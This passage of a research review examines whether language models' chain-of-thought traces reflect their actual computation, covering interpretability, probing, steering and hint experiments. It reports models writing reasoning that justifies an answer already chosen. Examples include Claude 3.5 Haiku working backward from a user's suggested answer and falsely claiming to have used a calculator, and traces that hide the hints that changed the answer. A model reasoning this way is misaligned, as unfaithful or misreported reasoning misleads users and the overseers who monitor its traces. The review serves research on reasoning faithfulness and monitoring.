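Invalid traces may also help by teaching a model how to lay out its work. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (Misra, Vinod and Dai, 2026), a model with about one billion parameters practised GSM8K problems, with rewards for right answers. Without any example traces beforehand, it solved 35.0% of problems in at least one of two attempts. That rose to 60.7% when it first trained on thousands of correct solutions, and to 69.3% when it first trained on only eight short traces containing nonsense such as "655 + 115 = 26".

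Eight wrong sums can't have taught the model arithmetic, so the improvement must have come from their layout. Eight correct sums gave 60.9%, and the difference is probably chance, since it is hard to see why wrong sums would work better. As with the invalid prompts, the model's own traces may have been valid by the end, because it had been trained on real problems.

Before that practice, average accuracy fell from 43.6% to 13.8% as the share of corrupted examples rose from zero to 100%. But two-thirds of the corrupted training sets contained wrong final answers, so invalid steps were not the only cause of the drop.

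An invalid trace can also contain useful parts. In the iGSM study, the shuffled sentences still included the names and values that later steps needed. That may be why the network with 30% of its sentences shuffled scored 75% at 15 operations, while the network with no trace scored 25%. Shuffling every sentence removed the advantage.

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained small models on a larger model's traces that ended in wrong answers. One task was Countdown, in which the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target. The small models solved almost none of these puzzles at first, 16% to 21% after training on wrong solutions, and 34% to 38% after training on right ones. Chandra and colleagues suggest that many wrong solutions contain valid steps worth learning. They also argue that models learn more easily from text that resembles their own.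 In support of this, rewriting human solutions in a model's style improved the results.

Finally, training tends to favour simple patterns that recur across examples over details that vary at random, which is called implicit regularisation. If each trace contains a different mistake, a model may learn the procedure the traces share and ignore the mistakes. Chandra and colleagues cite a study by Havrilla and Iyer (2024) in which models tolerated many isolated mistakes but only a few that spoiled every later step.

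Regularisation of this kind doesn't explain the swapped mazes well. Valmeekam and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they swapped a small share of the traces and recovered when they swapped all of them. If the network were averaging out noise, a few swapped traces should do little harm and a complete swap should do the most. The researchers conclude that consistency matters more than meaning. A network trained only on irrelevant traces can learn to ignore their content, just as the small arithmetic networks began to skip the middle step when it was wrong too often. When only some traces are irrelevant, neither using them nor ignoring them works every time.

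### From small models to large ones

Most of this evidence comes from small networks trained from scratch on a single task. Valmeekam and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B, which was pretrained on ordinary text, and write that their findings can carry over to pretrained models. Their results support only part of that claim. On corridor mazes, Qwen solved 99.7% after training without traces, 100% with correct traces and 98.0% with swapped ones. On a maze type with longer corridors, it solved 78.2%, 99.3% and 76.6%, respectively.

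Swapped traces did little damage in those mazes, but they didn't provide the large benefit they had given the small networks. Correct traces were clearly better on the mazes with longer corridors, though on caves they did worse than no traces (53.4% against 61.5%). The researchers acknowledge that Qwen may have seen maze problems before. Llama 3.1 8B, the largest model in the distillation study, did worse with incorrect traces than with none. If invalid traces help mainly by teaching a network basic facts about a task, the benefit should shrink in models that already know those facts.

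Large reasoning models also differ in the problems they work on, which often need many steps in a row. The iGSM results suggest that the content of a trace matters most on such problems. The filler results are consistent with this, since empty tokens helped on some tasks but had almost no overall effect on frontier models.

The rate of valid traces is harder to extrapolate. Puduppully and colleagues warn against applying their percentages to frontier systems, and the 31.6% figure comes from a tiny network tested on problems harder than any it trained on. But developers often reward large models for right answers without checking the steps, and ordinary models do sometimes reach right answers after wrong steps. The small-network results are a reason to measure validity separately on hard problems, because a model whose traces are nearly always valid on familiar problems may write many more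 invalid ones on longer problems it still solves.

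## Answers settled before the steps are written

A model can settle on an answer and then write steps that lead to it, and the resulting trace may read exactly like one in which the steps came first.

### A square root and a cosine

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs, as they had for 36 + 59, to compare Claude 3.5 Haiku's traces with its computation. One problem required the square root of 0.64. The graph showed Haiku computing the square root of 64, so the trace matched the computation at that level.

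Another problem required multiplying cos(23423) by 5. The user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku can't compute that cosine, at least not directly, but it gave the value as 0.8, and 0.8 × 5 is 4. In the graph, features for the suggested 4 and for the 5 led to features for "4 / 5 → 0.8", which led to features that promote writing an 8. Haiku had worked backward, dividing the suggested answer by 5 to find the value it needed.

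The researchers then suppressed each group of features in Haiku itself. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the response away from 0.8. Suppressing the later groups made the response less likely to begin with an 8.

They also varied the suggested answer. On the cosine problem, Haiku consistently wrote a trace that ended at whatever the user suggested. On the square root problem, it always got 8 for the square root of 64 and ended at the right answer, despite some second-guessing. This test, which requires no access to the model's internals, shows that the cosine answer depended on the suggestion. The graph shows how Haiku used the suggestion to choose the 0.8.

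A reader who checked only the step after the invented value would find nothing wrong, because 0.8 × 5 does equal 4. Checking the 0.8 might not help either, because cos(23423) is about 0.755 with the angle in radians, which rounds to 0.8. If the user had suggested 3, Haiku would have needed 0.6, and a reader with a calculator would have found the error. Even then, the reader would not know where the value came from.

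A corruption test could also mislead here. If an experimenter changed 0.8 to 0.6, Haiku might well answer 3. The test would correctly show that the answer depended on the written number, but not that Haiku had generated 0.8 to fit the answer.

In a third trace, Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator to find the cosine, although it had no calculator. The graph contained no sign of a real calculation, but the researchers can't rule out that their method missed one. They also chose these prompts with a clear idea of what they would find. The graph doesn't explain why Haiku used the user's answer.

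### Early answers on easy and hard questions

In the cosine problem, the user supplied the answer. A model can also reach one by itself and keep writing.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for early answers in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They used multiple-choice questions with four options. The easier questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of exam questions that mostly test recall, and the harder ones came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

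At many points in each trace, the team tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

- A probe read the model's internal activity over the text so far. Probes that read a single token did little better than chance, so the team used one that combines information from many tokens.
- In forced answering, they cut off the trace and asked the model to choose an option immediately.
- A monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the answer the model had reached, or reported that it had not reached one.

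On the easier questions, the probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the start of the trace, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. All three started near chance on the harder questions and generally improved together. Boppana and colleagues call a trace performative when the model is already strongly confident in its answer but keeps writing without revealing it. They measure this by the difference between the rates at which the probe and the monitor gain accuracy as the trace gets longer.

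| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

A value near zero means the two improve at about the same rate. Difficulty clearly affects the value, but GPT-OSS still scored 0.227 on the hard questions. Model size also affects it. On the easier questions, the probe for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the trace. The largest model presumably already knew many of the answers.

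"Performative" may be too harsh a word for some of these traces. The monitor can't identify an answer until the text indicates one, so the same gap would appear if a model had already computed the answer and then wrote out an honest derivation, just as a student might see at once that there are 29 pens and then show the working.

Boppana and colleagues also found that backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost exclusively in traces where the probe's prediction shifted a lot. This suggests that they often reflect real uncertainty. But the evidence was inconsistent on whether they occurred at the same point in the trace as the shifts in the prediction.

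Stopping the trace once the probe was confident cut token use by 80% on the easier questions and 30% on the harder ones, with similar accuracy. This is better evidence that the model didn't need much of the later text. But the later text could still correct an occasional answer. If it corrected one in a hundred, stopping early would lower average accuracy by only one percentage point.

### The sentence that settles the answer

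Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tried to find the exact sentence at which a model commits, meaning that its answer no longer changes afterwards. They cut each trace after every sentence, asked for the answer, and recorded the probability of the model's first choice. If pᵢ is that probability after sentence i, the sentence contributes

Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁.

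The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest Δᵢ. Suppose a model's confidence in the pen problem is 0.20 with no trace, 0.22 after "There are 4 boxes of 6 pens", 0.30 after "4 × 6 = 24", 0.94 after "24 + 5 = 29" and 0.96 after a check. The third sentence adds 0.64, more than any other, so it is the boundary.

Every trace in which confidence changes has a largest increase, so finding one doesn't show that the model decided suddenly. The size of the increase is better evidence. In traces by GPT-OSS 20B on competition mathematics, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest. In all the traces studied, confidence after the boundary stayed above the midpoint between the confidence with no trace and the confidence with the full trace.

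The boundary came after 13% to 23% of the trace for Google's Gemma 4 26B, depending on the task, and after 43% to 68% for GPT-OSS 20B. Scalena and colleagues therefore conclude that the model family matters more than the difficulty of the task.

They left out traces for problems that the model could already solve without one, and traces that raised its confidence in the right answer by less than 0.5. In the traces that remained, the model needed some of the written reasoning to reach its answer. In some of these, the model was first confident in a different answer, and those traces were more than twice as long as the ones that went straight to the final answer (688 tokens against 306). So this study covers answers that models settle partway through a trace, whereas in *Reasoning Theater* the model seems to have had its answer to many of the easy questions almost from the start.

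To compare the text on either side of the boundary, the researchers changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's traces by up to 5. The table shows how often the answer stayed the same.

| Share of numbers changed | Changes up to the boundary | Changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Scalena and colleagues describe the text after the boundary as epiphenomenal, a by-product with little or no influence on the answer. The table doesn't fully support this, because 28% of the answers changed when they changed half of the later numbers. Some of those answers may have changed because the edits altered a stated answer that the model then copied, which is the problem Garcia identified.

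The comparison is also uneven. When the researchers changed the earlier numbers, they deleted the rest of the trace, so the model had no later text to help it recover. When they changed the later numbers, they left the earlier part intact, which was already enough to produce the answer.

### When the text catches up

Li and colleagues' test of late steps gave only weak evidence that the model could do without them. They also compared when answers appeared in the written text with when they appeared inside the model. They studied nine open models on seven sets of questions using the logit lens, which converts the activity of an intermediate layer into probabilities for words, as if that layer were the last.

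At the end of each step, they counted the model as internally committed if the correct answer had a probability above 0.3. They separately checked whether the correct answer had appeared anywhere in the text so far. Their alignment score is

alignment = steps on which the two checks agree / all steps.

Suppose a trace has ten steps. The internal answer passes the threshold at step 4, and the text states it at step 9. The two checks match on steps 1 to 3, where both are negative, and on steps 9 and 10, where both are positive, so alignment is five steps out of ten, or 50%.

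The average across models and question sets was 61.9%, ranging from 4.4% to 91.6%. The other 38.1% of steps were not necessarily false or useless. In the example, steps 4 to 8 would count as mismatches even if they were a careful derivation that the model needed.

A high score can also mislead. If the logit lens never detects the answer, and the text states it only in the last of ten steps, the checks agree on nine of the ten steps. On one set of exam questions, alignment was about 90% for the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, but 19% for the 14-billion-parameter version. This gap seems at least as likely to come from how well the method reads each model as from how the models reason. The score also tracks the correct answer instead of the model's own, so a model that had firmly settled on a wrong answer would count as uncommitted.

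Li and colleagues found that 58.0% of the mismatches their detectors flagged were steps during which the internal reading hardly changed. They call these steps "confabulated", but they use the word to describe timing and don't claim that the steps did no computational work. Cutting the trace at one of these steps gave an accuracy 0.078 higher than cutting it at a random step. We would expect this if the answer was already available, but the result doesn't show what the remaining steps would have done.

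The team also removed the internal direction that corresponds to the answer word. For one model on one task, this switched 55% of answers between right and wrong. But the model also uses this direction to write the word, so removing it in a late layer could stop the model from giving the answer, regardless of how it had reached it.

Traces improved accuracy most on the tasks where alignment was lowest (r = −0.42), though this correlation depended heavily on one set of planning problems. If the correlation holds up, low alignment is not evidence that a trace was unnecessary.

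### Steering an early answer

An internal answer might be readable without affecting anything the model writes. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested this by changing it. They gave five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible. They recorded the internal activity just before the trace began and calculated

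w = average activity before a "yes" − average activity before a "no".

The closer a new question's activity is to the direction w, the more likely the model should be to end with "yes". This was tested by estimating how often a question the model answered "yes" would be closer to w than one it answered "no". On three of the four tasks, the figure was usually over 90%. On logic puzzles, where written reasoning helped most, it was between 69% and 88%.

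They then took questions the model had answered correctly and added a multiple of w at every token of its response to push the model towards the wrong answer. They compared this with equally strong pushes in random directions perpendicular to w. The comparison matters because a strong push can damage a model's reasoning, and a model guessing at random would change half of its yes-or-no answers. Steering along w always changed more answers than the random pushes.

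When an answer changed, another model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether the premises in the trace were true and whether the answer followed from them.

| | The answer follows | The answer does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| **All premises are true** | Sound reasoning, which should not lead to a wrong answer | Non-entailment: the trace says limes are the cheapest fruit, then rejects the statement that they are |
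| **At least one premise is false** | Confabulation: the trace says Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supports the wrong answer | Hallucination: the trace has a false premise, and the answer doesn't follow from it |

In a random sample of 200 of these traces, the judge labelled 108 as hallucination, 47 as confabulation, 40 as non-entailment and 5 as sound. The traces labelled hallucination, more than half of the sample, had both faults, and they became more common as the push got stronger. When the judge sorted the sample again, it gave the same label 81.5% of the time. General damage probably caused some of the changed answers.

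Cox and colleagues argue that the model's answer bypasses the written reasoning in the non-entailment cases, since the reasoning stays correct while the answer changes. But they were still steering the model when it wrote its answer, so the steering may have influenced the final word directly. They acknowledge this and suggest an experiment that stops steering before the answer.

The confabulation cases are ambiguous in a different way. Steering may have changed what the model recalled about Messi, and the model may then have reasoned from what it wrote. If so, the trace helped cause the answer. One way to check is to give an unsteered model the false premises without the conclusion and see whether it reaches the same wrong answer.

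Two simpler tests in the same paper are at least as informative. Replacing the trace with an ellipsis changed no more than 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Replacing it with a subtly wrong trace had a much larger effect on some tasks. It changed between 52% and 78% of the models' answers when the task was to spot anachronisms, although the direction w had predicted those answers almost perfectly. So even when a model's answer can be predicted before the trace, and the model can give that answer without the trace, a trace that supports a different answer can still change it.

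Steering GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model, had barely more effect than random pushes, even on the one task where its early answer was easy to read. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may depend more on what they write. Alternatively, this kind of steering may not work well on them.

### A readable answer may not be the preferred one

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton argues that reading an answer from a model's activity with a probe does not establish whether the model currently prefers that answer, whether the preference will last, or whether the information the probe reads causes the output.

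Dalton interrupted additions by the same Olmo models used in the study of written carries, asking for the total after each step. Before the trace began, the models could often give the right total. Their accuracy then fell sharply, stayed low or unstable through much of the trace, and recovered near the end. For any combination of model and problem length, at most 18.8% of runs gave the right total at the halfway point and at every later interruption.

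The fall shows that a right answer at the start of a trace need not be stable. It doesn't show that the models lost the answer, because interrupting a calculation may prompt a model to give a partial result, such as the sum of one column.

This objection applies most strongly to studies that rely on internal readings alone, as Li and colleagues did for their alignment score. Boppana and colleagues also asked the models for their answers, which directly tests their current preference. Scalena and colleagues asked after every sentence, so they could see whether the preference lasted. But cutting the reasoning short and asking for an answer shows what the model would answer if it had to stop there, which may differ from what it was going to write.

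Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, may have found a case in which a model overrides its early answer. Jo told Qwen3-8B that a car wash was 100 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive there to wash a car. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 responses.

Jo used an "activation oracle", a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. Just before Qwen stated its recommendation, the oracle output "walk" for 10 of 16 responses that recommended walking and for 5 of 6 that recommended driving. On unrelated text, it output "walk" only 17% of the time. Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that long reasoning occasionally overrides it.

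Six responses are too few to establish this, and the oracle was unreliable on them. Even when given activity from the written recommendation itself, it output "drive" for only three of the six. Its accuracy also depended heavily on how the question was worded. In the same kind of check on the walking responses, it was right in 2 of 16 cases when Jo asked what answer the model would give, and in 11 of 16 when the question named both options.

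### The final answer or the next word

A trace that compares several candidates has to name them, and just before the model writes each name, its activity must contain the information needed to write it. A probe could therefore seem to detect a decision when it has only detected the next word, as Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) point out in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*.

To separate the candidate a model is about to name from its final answer, the researchers used logic puzzles with several candidates. They looked at the moment just before the model first named a wrong candidate, in cases where it had not yet named the right one. They trained one probe to read the candidate about to appear and another to read the final answer. For Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time (chance was 23.4%) and the second 22.1% (chance was 18.6%).

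They also probed for the final answer as the model approached its conclusion. The probe was right 18.2% of the time sixteen tokens before the model wrote the answer there, and 85.7% one token before. A researcher who tested only that last position might find the answer easy to read and miss how late it became readable.

Results were very different on exam questions from MMLU, the source of the easier questions in *Reasoning Theater*. Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B with a similar probe that reads the whole trace so far. At one layer, the final-answer probe beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, compared with 23 for the next-option probe. The final-answer probe was 40 points above its baseline even before the trace had mentioned any option by letter. On questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5%. The next word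 therefore can't account for all early answers, at least on questions like these.

Han and colleagues can't say why the two settings differ, because the model, the task, the positions and the probe all changed between the two. They tried a matched comparison, but some of their probes failed to train.

In an exploratory test on the puzzles, researchers replaced the activity just before one candidate's name with activity from just before another's. The model then named the other candidate 70% of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% when they changed nothing. This fits the idea that naming a candidate and choosing an answer are separate, but the model may simply have considered the candidates in a different order and still worked out the right one.

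### What a probe needs to be combined with

Suppose a probe decodes 29 from a model's activity before the model has written any of the pen trace. This shows that information about the answer is already present, but an experimenter would need several other tests to show that the later steps had no causal role.

| Additional test | Possibility it addresses |
|---|---|
| Train a second probe, at the same position, to read the number about to appear | The first probe found the next number, not the final answer |
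| Cut the trace there and ask for the answer | The model has information about 29 but prefers another answer |
| Ask again after every later step | The preference for 29 is temporary |
| Change the later steps, including every statement of the answer | The later steps can still change the answer |

The last test is essential because it is the only one that changes the content of the steps. If the answer stays at 29 throughout a trace whose steps all lead to 29, we learn little about what the model would answer if the steps led to 31.

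Changing the later steps isn't conclusive by itself either, because a wrong number can make a model use information it wouldn't otherwise have used, as the Brown team found with GPT-OSS 20B. The experimenter should also repeat the test with the model's attention fixed to its ordinary patterns. If the answer still never changes, that is good evidence that the steps had no causal role on problems of that kind.

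When the later steps check an early answer, a working check leaves a right answer unchanged, so testing it requires a wrong one. An experimenter could steer the model towards 31 before the trace begins, then stop steering and let it write. If the model writes "4 × 6 = 24, and 24 + 5 = 29" but still answers 31, the early answer has bypassed the steps. If it answers 29, it has overridden the early answer, and the experimenter could then change the written 24 to find out whether the steps were responsible.

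## What checking the logic of a trace can establish

The experiments so far try to find out where a model's answer came from. Often the reader of a trace doesn't need to know.

### Accepting an answer and predicting a model

Barez and colleagues give the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. A typical trace gives the longest side as √(25 + 144) = √169 = 13 and the perimeter as 5 + 12 + 13 = 30. Anyone who knows Pythagoras's theorem can check these lines and accept 30 cm. The lines would prove the answer even if the model had memorised it and a corruption test showed that the model's output did not depend on them.

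Suppose the prompt also contains a false sum, "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". Barez and colleagues point out that a model may copy it into the last step and answer 32 without mentioning the source. Checking the logic is enough to reject this answer, but not to tell whether the model copied the sum or made a mistake in the addition. We could test this by changing the false sum to 34. If the answer changes to 34, the model is copying, and we can predict that it will repeat other wrong sums that users give it. If the prompt had contained the correct sum, the model might have copied that too, and checking the logic could not have revealed the copying because every line of the trace would have been valid.

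School examinations use a few worked solutions to predict whether a pupil can solve similar problems, as Richards, Sanz-Cruzado Puig and Mccreadie note in *Correct but Incomplete*. The prediction is sound only if the pupil really carried out the steps. Barez and colleagues give a medical example, in which a model copies a diagnosis from a similar case in its training data and justifies it with textbook knowledge. A doctor can use the justification to verify that diagnosis, but a hospital that used it to predict how the model would handle unfamiliar cases could be badly wrong.

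### What automatic judges test

People can't read every trace, so developers often ask another language model to judge the reasoning. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) tested whether such judges can find a step that doesn't follow from the earlier ones. They started with 450 solutions to competition mathematics problems, typically 13 steps long, in which people had marked every step as correct. A language model then rewrote one step from the middle of each solution so that it looked plausible but broke the logic, for example by changing "add 19x" to "subtract 19x".

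In one task, the judges saw the solution up to the rewritten step and decided whether that step followed. In another, they saw the whole solution and had to locate the bad step. The researchers also gave the judges the original solutions to measure false alarms.

| | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected the rewritten step | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| Rejected the original step (false alarm) | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
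| Reported an error in the altered solution | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Reported an error in the original solution (false alarm) | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |
| Located the rewritten step exactly | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |

False alarms should be more common on whole solutions than on single steps, because the judge can wrongly reject any of about 13 steps. If o4-mini wrongly rejected 10.4% of steps independently, it would report an error in 1 − 0.896¹³, or about 76%, of sound solutions. Its actual rate of 40.4% is lower but still a serious problem. If one solution in ten contained an error, only about a fifth of o4-mini's alarms would be correct.

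The judges also overlooked missing steps. When the researchers deleted 70% of the middle steps, the judges gave the solutions average scores of 2.9 to 3.3 out of 4 for completeness. GPT-4.1 gave them an average of 2.2 when it was shown what was missing. All three judges are older models, so current ones may do better.

Mittal and Arike call the rewritten steps "causal" errors, but they define causality as whether each step follows logically from the earlier ones, which is validity. The correct verdict on a solution would be the same if a person had written it instead of a model. In the pen problem, a judge should reject "4 × 6 = 26, 26 + 5 = 31" even if the 26 caused the model to answer 31.

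### Comparing the text with internal activity

In FaithCoT-Bench, Shen and colleagues tried something more ambitious, labeling whether each trace reflected the model's internal reasoning, but their two experts had only the text to judge from. The experts agreed closely on the final labels, but two people can agree about how a text reads and both be wrong about the computation behind it.

The experts were also more likely to call a trace unfaithful when its answer was wrong. They did so for 204 of the 393 traces with wrong answers (52%), compared with 185 of the 790 with right answers (23%). *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) concludes from this pattern that detecting unfaithfulness with automatic measures largely amounts to predicting accuracy. But the labels reflect more than accuracy, since the experts called 189 traces with wrong answers faithful. Among the automatic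 methods that Shen and colleagues compared, language-model judges usually came closest to the experts, as expected given that both were reading the same text.

In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tried to add evidence from inside a model. They ran each finished trace through an open model and translated its internal activity into the words that activity made it more likely to write. They then trained a classifier on the words that best separated faithful traces from unfaithful ones. In one comparison, the internal activity and the written text followed more similar paths when the trace was faithful.

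The team used the labels from FaithCoT-Bench and from BonaFide, a collection that records whether a trace acknowledges following a misleading hint. The classifier's balanced accuracy averaged about 74% to 75% over five sets of traces, compared with 50% for guessing. Small language models that judged only the text scored 50% and 58%.

But the open models were Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, and other models had written most of the traces, so the internal activity usually came from a model reading the trace, not from the model that had produced the answer. That activity depends only on the question and the text, so the classifier would give two identical traces the same score even if one model had used its steps and the other had ignored them.

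*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares two maps of how the sentences in a trace relate. One comes from attribution graphs, like those for Haiku. The other is meant to represent the displayed reasoning, but it also comes from internal activity, averaged over each sentence, so this isn't quite a comparison between the computation and the text. The researchers tested their score against the FaithCoT-Bench labels, so a good result shows agreement with the experts' reading of the text.

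Interventions on internal activity can mislead too. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) studied explanations that models gave after answering. A sentence claiming that an expert favoured a particular wrong option made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, and their explanations rarely mentioned the sentence. In one model, an internal direction encoded the suggested option very accurately (R² = 0.95), and intervening on it changed what the model was likely to write in its explanation. But intervening on a direction fitted to scrambled labels had an effect 61% to 76% as large, so most of the original effect did not depend on the information the direction was supposed to carry.

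A different approach is to measure logical support and the model's dependence on the same trace. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, first identify the earlier steps that justify each step. They then compare the model's predictions when it can see only those steps with its predictions when it can see everything before. For a step A, let S be the earlier steps that justify it, R the other earlier steps and q the question. If I measures how much information one thing gives about another, then

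I(A; S, R | q) = I(A; S | q) + I(A; R | q, S).

The left side is the step's total dependence on earlier text. The first term on the right is the part the trace's logic accounts for, and the last term is extra dependence, which Liu and colleagues count as unfaithful. If a trace for the pen problem mentions that the boxes are blue, and removing this remark changes how likely the model is to answer 29, the remark contributes to the last term.

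On mathematics and multi-step factual questions, models were less certain of their answers when more of this dependence was unfaithful, but the link with correctness was weak or inconsistent. The measure can't detect when a model gets 29 straight from the question, because every term is conditioned on the question, which leaves almost no dependence on the trace to divide up.

### Is an omission evidence against the steps?

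*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* argues that a trace alone is not enough to explain an answer. Part of Barez and colleagues' case is that many components of a network work at once, whereas text presents one step after another. For 24 ÷ 3, a model might recall the answer, recognise 24 from the eight times table and calculate the division at the same time. A trace that describes long division would present at most one of these possible causes.

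This is a good reason not to assume that the text matches the computation. The two could still match, because many parallel operations can together carry out one written step, and the steps can still happen in order.

They also cite experiments with hints. In one, researchers put an answer into the prompt, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only about 39%. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2026) object to the conclusion that researchers usually draw from such results. Any short account of a complicated process leaves things out, so a trace that doesn't mention the hint may be incomplete without being false about the rest.

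Zaman and Srivastava gave three small models hints that pointed to an answer they would not otherwise have chosen. A hint could be a Stanford professor's opinion, a piece of metadata, or black squares marking an option. The researchers kept the cases in which the model switched to the suggested answer. In every setting, at least 80% of the traces did not mention the hint and so would count as unfaithful under the usual test. The researchers then applied other tests to these traces.

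Replacing the whole trace with an ellipsis changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one. Those answers depended on the trace. In a second test, the researchers trained the model to forget the content of one step and checked whether its answer *without* a trace changed. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the traces they could test contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten. This suggests that the model relied on the knowledge expressed in the step, but it doesn't show that the model used the written step. Longer traces also have more chances to pass this test, since one such step is enough.

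They also sampled many traces for each question to see whether the model would eventually mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 traces from Gemma 3 4B mentioned it was close to 90%. The chance would be about that high even if each trace independently had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is about 89%. Someone who reads a single trace would still usually see no mention of it.

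Extra samples made little difference for metadata and black-square hints in the small models. Zaman and Srivastava argue that if models mentioned hints at random, the rate should have risen for all three kinds of hint. But a very low chance of mentioning a hint would also keep the rate nearly flat, so the sampling results don't settle whether the omissions come from compression.

Their strongest evidence separates the hint's direct effect from its effect through the trace. Let x be the question and c the trace the model writes for it. Let x′ be the question with the hint and c′ the trace written for that version, which doesn't mention the hint. If p is the probability of the suggested answer, then

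direct effect = average of [p(x′, c) − p(x, c)]

indirect effect = average of [p(x, c′) − p(x, c)].

To measure the indirect effect, they removed the hint from the question but kept the trace the model had written after seeing it. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the trace had a statistically significant effect on the probability of the suggested answer for all three small models on all three sets of questions. So the hint influenced the answer partly through the trace, even though the trace never mentioned it. The direct effect was often about as large.

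This is good evidence that those traces had a causal role, but it doesn't show which part of the text mattered. Some traces stated an answer, and the model could have copied it, as in Garcia's experiments. Removing every statement of the answer from c′ would show whether the steps had an effect of their own. The results were also less uniform for larger models. With the metadata hint, Qwen3-32B's traces made the suggested answer *less* likely.

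Zaman and Srivastava are right that omitting a hint from a trace doesn't prove that the stated steps were unused. But Barez and colleagues also require a faithful trace to disclose every important cause, and a hint that changes the answer is clearly one. A trace can therefore be part of how the model reached its answer and still fail their definition. The omission matters a lot to anyone predicting what the model would answer without the hint.

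The remaining disagreement is partly about emphasis. Zaman and Srivastava warn that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, though they don't claim that all traces are faithful. Barez and colleagues now cite this warning but reply that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is still dangerous. Both papers recommend testing what a trace causes instead of relying on how it reads.

### Correct but incomplete traces

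In the experiments by Zaman and Srivastava, the hint changed the model's original answer. Richards and colleagues instead put the right answer into the prompt as a user's guess. They tested six open models with seven or eight billion parameters on science, arithmetic and yes-or-no questions. For each model, one of the researchers read the traces from 30 cases in which the model answered wrongly without the guess and correctly with it.

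For each model, 90% to 100% of the traces did not mention the guess, and 37% to 59% of those gave a logically valid derivation of the answer. Across all six models, about 87 of the 180 traces met both conditions. A reader could accept these answers based on the steps. But the reader would be wrong to infer that the model could solve the same problems unaided, because the researchers had selected problems that it got wrong without the guess.

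Richards and colleagues go further and describe these derivations as valid reasoning that did not cause the answer, but they didn't test this. The guess may have led the model to write better steps, and those steps may have produced the answer. In the pen problem, a model that normally misreads the number of loose pens might read it correctly after seeing a guess of 29, write 24 + 5 and use both numbers to get its answer. Changing the 24 to 26 would help distinguish this model from one that copied the guess.

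Some answers may also have changed for reasons unrelated to the content of the guess. Any change to a prompt can alter an answer, and the researchers do not report comparing the guess with an irrelevant sentence of similar length. On the arithmetic questions, Qwen 2.5 7B was already right 89.5% of the time and improved only to 92.0%, so the change in the prompt alone could account for many of its corrected answers there.

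The study can't show how common such traces are in ordinary use, as Richards and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest relying more on systems that break a task into recorded actions, such as searches and calculations with external tools. Such a record is better evidence than the model's statement that it used a calculator, because the recorded action took place. But the answer might still not depend on the action's result.

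### When a model can't do without a trace

A more optimistic argument is that a trace must be informative if the model can't solve the problem without it. Barez and colleagues discuss a version in which the trace is part of the computation rather than a report written afterwards. This is worth taking seriously for long problems, because one forward pass can perform only a limited number of operations in a row.

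Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of problems without a trace and 90% with one. Writing a trace helps, but the gain alone doesn't show that the content of the steps matters, because filler and even invalid traces can improve answers. We would also have to replace the traces with filler of the same length and, in a separate test, change the numbers in the original traces. If accuracy falls to 20% with filler, and the answers follow the changed numbers, the content of the traces has a causal role in the answers.

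Even then, the result describes the set of problems as a whole. The model could solve 20 problems in every 100 without the trace, so as many as 20 of its 90 right answers may not have needed it. Barez and colleagues suggest judging faithfulness task by task, but someone relying on a particular answer would need to test that answer's trace. It is even harder to infer that a model didn't use a trace from the fact that it can do without it, because models have backup ways of reaching an answer.

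Showing that a step is necessary also doesn't show that it describes the model's computation. A model may need to write 24 to find the total number of pens, whether it got 24 by recalling the product or by combining several rough estimates. Li and colleagues similarly conclude that a trace can improve accuracy without revealing when the model formed its answer.

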